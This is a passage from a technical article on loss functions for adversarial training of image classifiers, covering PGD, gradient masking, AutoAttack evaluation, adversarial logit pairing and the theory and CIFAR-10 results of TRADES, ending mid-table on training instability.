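# Training losses for adversarial robustness: margin-based and divergence-based objectives

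## Adversarial training and what its loss function measures

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, so that small changes chosen by an attacker don't change its answer. Someone who knows the weights of an ordinarily trained network can usually turn a correct answer into a wrong one by altering the image too faintly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the algorithm repeatedly attacks the network in its current state. After each attack, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the images the attack produced.

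Researchers have proposed many loss functions for adversarial training, and most belong to one of two families. Margin-based losses focus on images that the network gets wrong or only just gets right. Divergence-based losses penalise any difference between the network's output on a clean image and on its perturbed copy. Researchers usually test these losses on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

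### Logits, cross-entropy and KL divergence

For each class the network outputs a score, the logit $z_i$, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, depends only on the probability of the true class $y$:

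$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) = -\log p_y$$

If the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.665$, or about 0.41. If an attacker's change moves the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0, the probabilities become 0.331, 0.547 and 0.122, the model predicts the second class, and the cross-entropy rises to 1.10.

Write $p$ for the probabilities on the clean image and $q$ for those on its perturbed copy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

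$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.24. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order ($\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.25).

Cross-entropy on a label is a special case of KL divergence. The label is a probability distribution with all its weight on the true class, and the KL divergence from that distribution to $q$ is $-\log q_y$, which is the cross-entropy. So a loss can pull the output on the perturbed image towards either the label or the output on the clean image, and this choice accounts for much of the difference between the two families.

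### The threat model and the min-max problem

A threat model states what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. Research on these losses mostly assumes a white-box attacker, meaning one with full access to the network's architecture and weights (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). This attacker may add to the image $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$. Most often $S$ is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a budget $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values may change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also restricts $S$ to perturbations that leave a valid image.

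Such a budget rests on the contested assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point to evidence that commonly used budgets allow perceptible changes.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly all later work starts from, a minimum over a maximum:

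$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights and $L$ the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. The formula is attractive because a small loss at the worst allowed perturbation guarantees a small loss at all the others, including those nobody has thought to try.

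Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network. The problem is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The weight update is also not fully justified in theory. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole problem if the function is continuously differentiable. Common network components violate that condition, and the attack finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

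### Projected gradient descent

The attack that stands in for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$ inside the budget.
2. Feed the perturbed image to the network and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to every pixel value.
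3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back: wherever a pixel value has left the budget, set it to the nearest legal value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In one line:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\delta}\, \mathrm{CE}(q^{(k)}, y)\big)$$

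where $q^{(k)}$ is the output on $x + \delta^{(k)}$. Take a pixel with a clean value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If it starts at 103 and the sign stays positive, it goes to 105 and then to 107; the next step would take it to 109, and the projection puts it at 108. A number after the name gives the steps, so PGD-20 is this loop run twenty times.

Standard adversarial training then applies cross-entropy to the result. With $q$ now the output on the final perturbed image, the loss for one example is

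$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} = -\log q_y$$

and the perturbation counts as a constant when the weights change. The clean output $p$ appears nowhere in it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ instead of PGD's several, so it needs far less computation. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients.

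For CIFAR-10, Madry et al. trained against PGD with 7 steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Their wide network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image.

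### Two senses of margin

"Margin" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend. The output margin is the true class's score minus the best score among the other classes:

$$m(x, y) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

For the clean image above it is $2 - 1 = 1$, and for the perturbed copy $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Some losses use the same difference in probabilities. The input margin is a distance in pixel space. Ding and colleagues define it as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

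$$d(x, y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x + \delta$$

Both margins are zero on the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, but away from it one can change without the other. Doubling every logit in the example doubles the output margin and raises the probability of the true class from 0.665 to 0.867, but it changes no decisions, so the input margin stays the same. The input margin is the one that matters for robustness, but estimating it requires a search. Many losses use the output margin as a substitute because every forward pass already provides it.

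Differences in input margin are a reason to give some examples extra weight. With a budget of 8/255, an image whose margin is 12/255 is already safe, and pushing the boundary further from it gains no robust accuracy. An image with a margin of 7/255 is vulnerable, but a slight shift of the boundary would make it safe. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, so the attacker doesn't have to change it, and the network must learn to classify the clean image correctly before it can be robust there. With a plain average over the training set, the network uses part of its limited capacity on images that are already safe.

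This argument calls for some caution, because cross-entropy already favours hard examples. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is $q_y - 1$, which has magnitude 0.67 for the perturbed image above, with $q_y = 0.331$, and 0.01 for an image with $q_y = 0.99$. An explicit weight therefore adds to a weighting that already exists. Some images are also hard because they are ambiguous. Ding and colleagues stress how widely ambiguity varies within collected data, though they use this to argue a different point, that a single budget for all images is probably a poor choice.

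### Penalising disagreement

A divergence penalty adds a term such as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ to the loss, where $p$ and $q$ are the network's class probabilities before and after the attack. The term does not include the label $y$, so it is small when $p$ and $q$ are similar, even if both favour the wrong class.

Two examples with two classes show how the divergence penalty differs from cross-entropy. If the true class has probability 0.1 on both the clean and the perturbed image, the network is wrong on both and cross-entropy on the perturbed image is 2.30, but the divergence is zero. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.99 on the clean image to 0.70 on the perturbed one, the network is right on both, but the divergence is 0.31. The penalty would be useless on its own, because a network that returns the same output for every image has zero divergence everywhere. It is therefore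 always combined with a term that contains the label. The best-known example is TRADES, which penalizes the difference between clean and perturbed outputs.

The two families overlap. MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, also contains a divergence term. A divergence penalty can also enlarge margins without an explicit margin term. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain its penalty as pushing the decision boundary away from the data, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) lists TRADES among the margin-maximisation methods. The division is best read as grouping losses by the terms they contain, not by how the trained network behaves.

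### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and robust overfitting

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Like the inner maximum, the exact value is out of reach, and as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain, what researchers report is an upper bound. They run an attack and count the images that survive it. A better attack can only lower the figure, so a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack next to it. (Certified methods prove lower bounds, often far below the truth.)

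Measured robustness also depends on when training stops. Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that it hurts a lot in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust test error, meaning 100% minus robust accuracy, under PGD-10. The error reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. The error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and from 44.1% to 50.6% in their own run of TRADES on CIFAR-10. The eight-point difference between two checkpoints of the first CIFAR-10 run is large compared with the gains that papers claim for new losses, a problem discussed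 in "Comparisons with the training recipe held fixed".

### Gradient masking, and why AutoAttack replaced PGD-20

For some years the usual test of robustness was PGD with about 20 steps. PGD depends on the gradient, so if the gradient does not lead towards adversarial examples, PGD fails to find them even when there are many, and the network looks more robust than it is. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Standard adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on it.

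They also listed symptoms of gradient masking. It is suspicious if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if attacks without access to gradients beat attacks with it, or if random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. A larger perturbation budget should raise the attacker's success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. Masking still occurs in recent defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to make progress.

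For anyone comparing losses, the awkward part is that a loss can cause masking by accident, merely by making the logits large. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by ten raises $p_y$ to 0.99995. Every coefficient in the formula is then close to zero, and at larger scales floating-point arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The model's decisions do not change, but PGD has no gradient to follow. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rescaled the logits of a TRADES model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

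Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's failures on this dependence on scale and on the fixed step size, and built AutoAttack to get around both. It consists of four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
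- **APGD with the DLR loss.** The difference of logits ratio is $-(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)/(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})$, where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 it equals −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplication by ten. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, in effect an estimate of the input margin.
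- **Square Attack.** A random search with 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks have no settings to tune, which removes a common cause of weak tests, whether deliberate or accidental.

Changing the loss seems to have strengthened PGD more than replacing its fixed step size. Average robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy. It fell to 54.00% under Auto-PGD on the same loss, and to 48.53% when Auto-PGD used the DLR loss.

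Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. Four CIFAR-10 models, including those from Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020), show why the ensemble needs a variety of attacks. All figures are percentages. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the first row and the nearly identical 0.031 for the rest.

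| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

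An attack on cross-entropy barely lowers the Atzmon model's accuracy, but an attack on the DLR loss halves it. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy the most. For standard adversarial training, the four attacks together lowered robust accuracy by only three points, so the old conjecture about PGD was nearly right for the networks it originally described. It does not hold in general, and networks trained with a modified loss can be among the exceptions. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART and extra unlabelled data, and measured 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

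AutoAttack became the accepted test largely through RobustBench, the public leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, which uses it by default. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that are randomised, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack is reliable on them. It also flags results that look doubtful and records any lower robust accuracy obtained with an attack tailored to the model. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

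*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack images at a budget of 8/255, so such an attack would seldom succeed in practice. This is a fair objection to using the benchmark figures to predict real-world security. The objection is weaker when comparing which of two losses leaves fewer adversarial examples within a given budget, because those examples exist whether or not a detector can catch them.

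## TRADES, a penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed outputs

### Adversarial logit pairing

TRADES had a close predecessor. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier defences had error rates of about 99% against strong multi-step attacks. They thought that the label left out something useful. It puts a clean photograph and its perturbed copy in the same class, but thousands of other photographs belong to that class too, and nothing in the standard loss marks the copy as closer to its original than to any of those. So they added a term that penalises the squared difference between the two sets of logits. With $z(x)$ for the vector of logits, $x'$ for the perturbed image and $w$ for the weight of the new term, the loss for one image is

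$$L_{\mathrm{ALP}} = \mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \mathrm{CE}(q, y) + w\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

Adding the last term raised accuracy on ImageNet under the tested white-box attacks from 3.9% to 27.9%. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, ran for at most ten steps, and were all targeted, meaning the attacker aims at one particular wrong class. Accuracy rose less on smaller data sets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

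The ImageNet result stood for about four months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran targeted PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class 98.6% of the time. Raising the step count from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code was enough to lower accuracy considerably. The loss surface was bumpy around many images, so PGD needed more steps than on an ordinary network, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues replied privately that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so the 0.6% is more direct evidence against the released model and the ten-step test than against the 27.9%.

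Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the method departs from the min-max problem. Part of its loss is computed on clean images, which the min-max formula leaves out. For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues also trained on targeted examples, so the inner search lowered the loss for one chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss for the true class. A network that resists perturbations towards one wrong class can still be fooled by perturbations in other directions.

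*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) compares models trained with and without the pairing term, using attacks with tuned step sizes and many random restarts. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale (twice the usual limit), networks trained on half clean and half perturbed images kept 10.5% accuracy with pairing and 7.3% without. When every training image was perturbed, pairing made no real difference (6.4% and 6.7%). A model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, dropped from 31.8% to 3.6% under the stronger attack. Two variants from the original paper that need less computation did worse. One of them, logit squeezing, penalises large logits, and its accuracy on MNIST fell from 70.6% under default PGD to 5.0% after 10,000 restarts.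 Pairing perturbed images with clean ones may therefore help a little, but much less than the weaker attack had suggested.

### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty from theory. They work with two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$, and a network that outputs a single score $f(x)$, whose sign is its answer. The product $f(x)y$ is then positive exactly when the answer is right. The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong, or one minus the clean accuracy:

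$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0]$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can flip the answer:

$$R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and } f(X)f(X') \le 0 \text{ for some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X]$$

The robust error is the sum of the two:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

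This is an exact identity. An attacker may leave the input alone, so every misclassified input already counts as a robust error, and a correctly classified one counts only if some allowed change flips it. The AutoAttack figures of Croce and Hein show how the split looks in practice. Their standard adversarially trained network had a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. For TRADES the figures were 15.1% and 31.8%. TRADES gave up about two points on clean images and won back eleven near the boundary. (The boundary errors are lower bounds.)

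Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy distribution to show that reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$. Labels alternate between strips, starting with $-1$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ there are ten strips. The Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable label, follows the strips and makes no natural errors. But every point lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring strip, so a small perturbation can change the classifier's output. For example, a point at 0.23, with label $-1$, can be moved to 0.33, where the classifier outputs $+1$. A classifier that always outputs $+1$ is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its output.

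| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant classifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The constant classifier is the better of the two under attack and useless otherwise. I would be cautious about applying this example to photographs, because its attacker changes the true label as well as the classifier's answer. The point at 0.33 belongs to the other class. The example proves that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict when the attacker's budget is as wide as the gap between classes, but not that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has the same cause.

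### The upper bound

Neither error count has a useful gradient, so training needs a surrogate loss $\phi$, applied to the product $f(x)y$. Common choices are the hinge loss $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$ and the logistic loss $\log_2(1 + e^{-\alpha})$. Zhang and colleagues require $\phi$ to be classification-calibrated: whenever one label is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign must cost strictly more on average than the best available score. ("Losses derived from consistency theory" takes up what happens to this property under attack.)

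For such losses Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had shown in 2006 that a small surrogate loss guarantees a small error. Write $R_\phi(f)$ for the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$, and a star for the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) - R_{\mathrm{nat}}^* \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\big)$$

where $\psi$ is a convex function that depends only on $\phi$. For the hinge loss it is just $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. Theorem 3.1 in the TRADES paper extends this to the robust error. For any $\lambda > 0$,

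$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R_{\mathrm{nat}}^* \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

with the maximum over all $X'$ within $\epsilon$ of $X$. The proof is short:

1. Split the robust error into natural and boundary error, and bound the natural part with the 2006 result.
2. The boundary error counts inputs that are near the boundary and correctly classified. Drop the second condition. The count can only grow.
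3. An input is near the boundary when some allowed $X'$ has a score of the opposite sign, so that $f(X)f(X')$ is negative. Dividing by $\lambda$ leaves the sign alone.
4. Replace the count by $\phi$, which is at least 1 wherever the count is 1.

(The theorem only requires $\phi(0) \ge 1$. Step 4 needs $\phi \ge 1$ for all negative arguments too, which holds for every loss the paper lists.)

The last term no longer contains the label. It compares the network's score on an input with its score on the perturbed copy, and this comparison became the divergence penalty.

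### From the theorem to the loss

The theorem suggests minimising a surrogate loss on clean data plus a penalty for disagreement. The loss that people actually train with is

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = -\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. For the image in the previous section with logits 2, 1 and 0 before the attack and 1, 1.5 and 0 after it, the first term is 0.41 and the divergence 0.24. With $\beta = 6$, the usual value on CIFAR-10, the loss is $0.41 + 1.44 = 1.85$, and the penalty makes up more than three quarters of it. With $\beta = 1$ it would be 0.65, well below the 1.10 of standard adversarial training on the same pair. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, prove that for two classes the TRADES loss at $\beta = 1$ never exceeds the standard one, provided the perturbed image is the harder of the two. That helps to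 explain why useful values of $\beta$ are so much larger than 1.

Several steps lie between the theorem and this formula, and the guarantee doesn't survive all of them.

Because of step 2 of the proof, a misclassified input near the boundary counts twice, once as a natural error and once in the penalty. Suppose the true class has probability 0.4 on the clean image and 0.7 on the perturbed one. The perturbation has corrected the prediction, but the divergence is 0.19, and at $\beta = 6$ the penalty (1.15) is larger than the cross-entropy (0.92). Training still pulls the two outputs together. The upper bound remains valid, but this makes it a questionable training signal, so MART treats misclassified images differently ("MART, extra weight on misclassified examples").

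Zhang and colleagues also leave out $\psi^{-1}$. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and rely on $\lambda$ to compensate approximately. Leaving it out changes nothing with the hinge loss. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, $\psi^{-1}$ is very steep near zero. An excess loss of 0.01 still permits an excess error of about 12 percentage points, and an excess loss a hundred times smaller permits about 1.2 points. A constant weight can't reproduce this curve, so the sum that training minimises is no longer a bound on the robust error.

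The extension to more than two classes is a heuristic, as the paper states. It replaces $\phi$ with a multi-class loss between two output vectors, for which implementations use the KL divergence. It also moves $\lambda$ outside the loss, which changes what the penalty responds to. In the two-class formula with the hinge loss, the penalty is zero when both scores have the same sign and their product is at least $\lambda$. The KL divergence also penalises a fall in confidence that leaves the predicted class unchanged, such as the drop from 0.99 to 0.70 in the previous section.

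Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. They support this with an existence proof, Theorem 3.2, which shows that for any size of robust error there is some distribution, classifier and $\lambda$ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal. The proof uses two input points and a classifier whose score is negative everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty negligible. Because the proof relies on a case where the penalty contributes almost nothing, it does not show how loose the bound is for an image classifier.

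The TRADES paper tests the bound on a real but easy problem, telling the digit 1 from the digit 3 in MNIST with the hinge loss. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which the paper describes as very small. That is small in absolute terms, but the robust error in those runs was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

The theorem therefore motivates TRADES but doesn't prove that it works. This isn't an argument against the loss, which should be judged by its test results, like any other.

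### The training loop

For each batch of images, TRADES training runs as follows:

1. Compute the clean prediction $p$ for every image.
2. Start the perturbed copy at the clean image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.
3. Run PGD from there, with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ in place of the cross-entropy, for ten steps on CIFAR-10.
4. Update the weights to lower $-\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averaged over the batch.

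The noise in step 2 is tiny, about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, but the search fails without it. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the perturbed copy's logit for class $i$ is $q_i - p_i$. If the copy starts exactly at the clean image, $q$ equals $p$ and the divergence is at its minimum, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero and the copy never moves. Standard adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because the cross-entropy gradient at the clean image involves $p_y - 1$, which is not zero. The small size of the noise hardly matters, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The copy moves by the full 0.007 each time and can reach the edge of the 0.031 budget in five steps.

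TRADES and logit pairing differ most in the inner search. Logit pairing searches for the perturbed image with the highest classification loss, then penalises how far its logits have moved. TRADES searches for the perturbed image that makes its penalty largest. The penalties also respond differently to the same change in logits. If the clean and perturbed logits are equal, adding 3 to every perturbed logit changes none of the probabilities, so the KL divergence in TRADES stays at zero, but the squared difference in logit pairing rises to 27 over three classes. The TRADES penalty needs no labels, so it can also be used to train on unlabelled images (see "How much the loss matters with more data and larger models").

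### The original results

Zhang and colleagues first varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031. All accuracies are percentages.

| $\beta$ | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.53 | 91.31 |
| 0.4 | 41.50 | 87.91 |
| 1 | 44.68 | 87.01 |
| 2 | 48.22 | 85.22 |
| 3 | 49.67 | 83.82 |
| 4 | 50.25 | 82.90 |
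| 5 | 50.64 | 81.72 |

As $\beta$ increases, each gain in robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, robust accuracy rose about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between 1 and 5 it rose about one point, and over the last step, from 4 to 5, only a third of a point. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% as $\beta$ went from 0.1 to 5, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being an easier task.

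For the main comparison they used WRN-34-10, a much larger network. With $\beta = 6$ it reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With $\beta = 1$ it beat that network on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%. The $\beta = 6$ network still had 56.43% accuracy when they ran PGD for 1,000 steps, a test that the released logit-pairing model failed. Some of the other attacks in the paper were much weaker. Under their run of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the same network kept 81.24% accuracy, about 25 points more than under PGD, so the choice of attack could change the measured robust accuracy far more than the choice of loss.

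TRADES still led by nine points under AutoAttack. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the loss, because the two networks' training also differed in other ways (see "Comparisons with the training recipe held fixed").

TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet and drew about 2,000 submissions. Attackers could query a model but saw only its predicted labels, and the score was the average $\ell_2$ norm of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. The TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.41%. The contest was a useful check because outsiders had a strong incentive to break the model. The result is weaker evidence about the loss itself, because entries also differed in architecture and training, and an attacker without gradients is weaker than the white-box attacker in the CIFAR-10 tests.

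### Saturation at high penalty weights

The sweep stopped at $\beta = 5$, where robust accuracy was still rising slowly. Wu and colleagues tested larger values, also with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but they measured robustness with AutoAttack and ran each setting three times.

| $\beta$ | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 83.62 | 81.45 | 79.42 | 77.91 | 76.60 | 75.74 | 75.03 |
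| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 46.92 | 48.04 | 48.53 | 48.20 | 48.39 | 47.72 | 47.64 |

Robust accuracy peaks at $\beta = 9$, though it varies by no more than half a point between 6 and 15. Clean accuracy falls throughout the range as $\beta$ increases. Beyond about 9, a heavier penalty therefore lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy, so $\beta$ trades one for the other only over the lower part of its range. The decomposition shows why: boundary error is lower at $\beta = 21$ than at 9 (27.4% against 30.9%), but natural error has grown by more than the difference.

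Wu and colleagues attribute the plateau to a failure of optimisation, arguing that outputs on perturbed images differ so much from those on clean ones that the penalty is hard to reduce, whatever its weight. They tested two ways to make the penalty easier to reduce. The first takes an intermediate image from the PGD search and replaces the divergence with two smaller ones, between the clean and intermediate images and between the intermediate and final images. The second adds a reward for high entropy, which means less confident predictions. The first did best at a weight of 12, with 80.31% clean and 49.41% robust accuracy, and the second at a weight of 21, with 81.23% and 49.04%.

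I would compare the larger weights with those in plain TRADES cautiously. By the paper's lemma, at least for two classes, the two shorter divergences add up to less than the single long one, so a weight of 12 on their sum is a milder penalty than it looks. A comparison at equal clean accuracy is fairer. Plain TRADES with $\beta = 6$ has 81.45% clean and 48.04% robust accuracy, so the entropy reward adds about one point of robust accuracy. This gives some support to the explanation that optimisation difficulty causes the plateau, but the plateau rose by only a point, so that difficulty is probably not the only cause.

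### Runs that look more robust than they are

The failure of logit pairing raises an obvious worry about TRADES, which also trains a network to give matching outputs on pairs of images. For years nobody had tested TRADES specifically for it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, did, and found that some training runs go the same way. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with $\beta = 3$, a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. Two runs that differed only in the random seed came out like this, in percentages:

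| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable run has higher accuracy than the stable run on clean images and under PGD-10, but half the robust accuracy. Anyone who picks checkpoints by PGD accuracy, as is common, would choose it. Square Attack lowers its accuracy far more than PGD does, which suggests gradient masking.

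How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 for each combination of settings, and called a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
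| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

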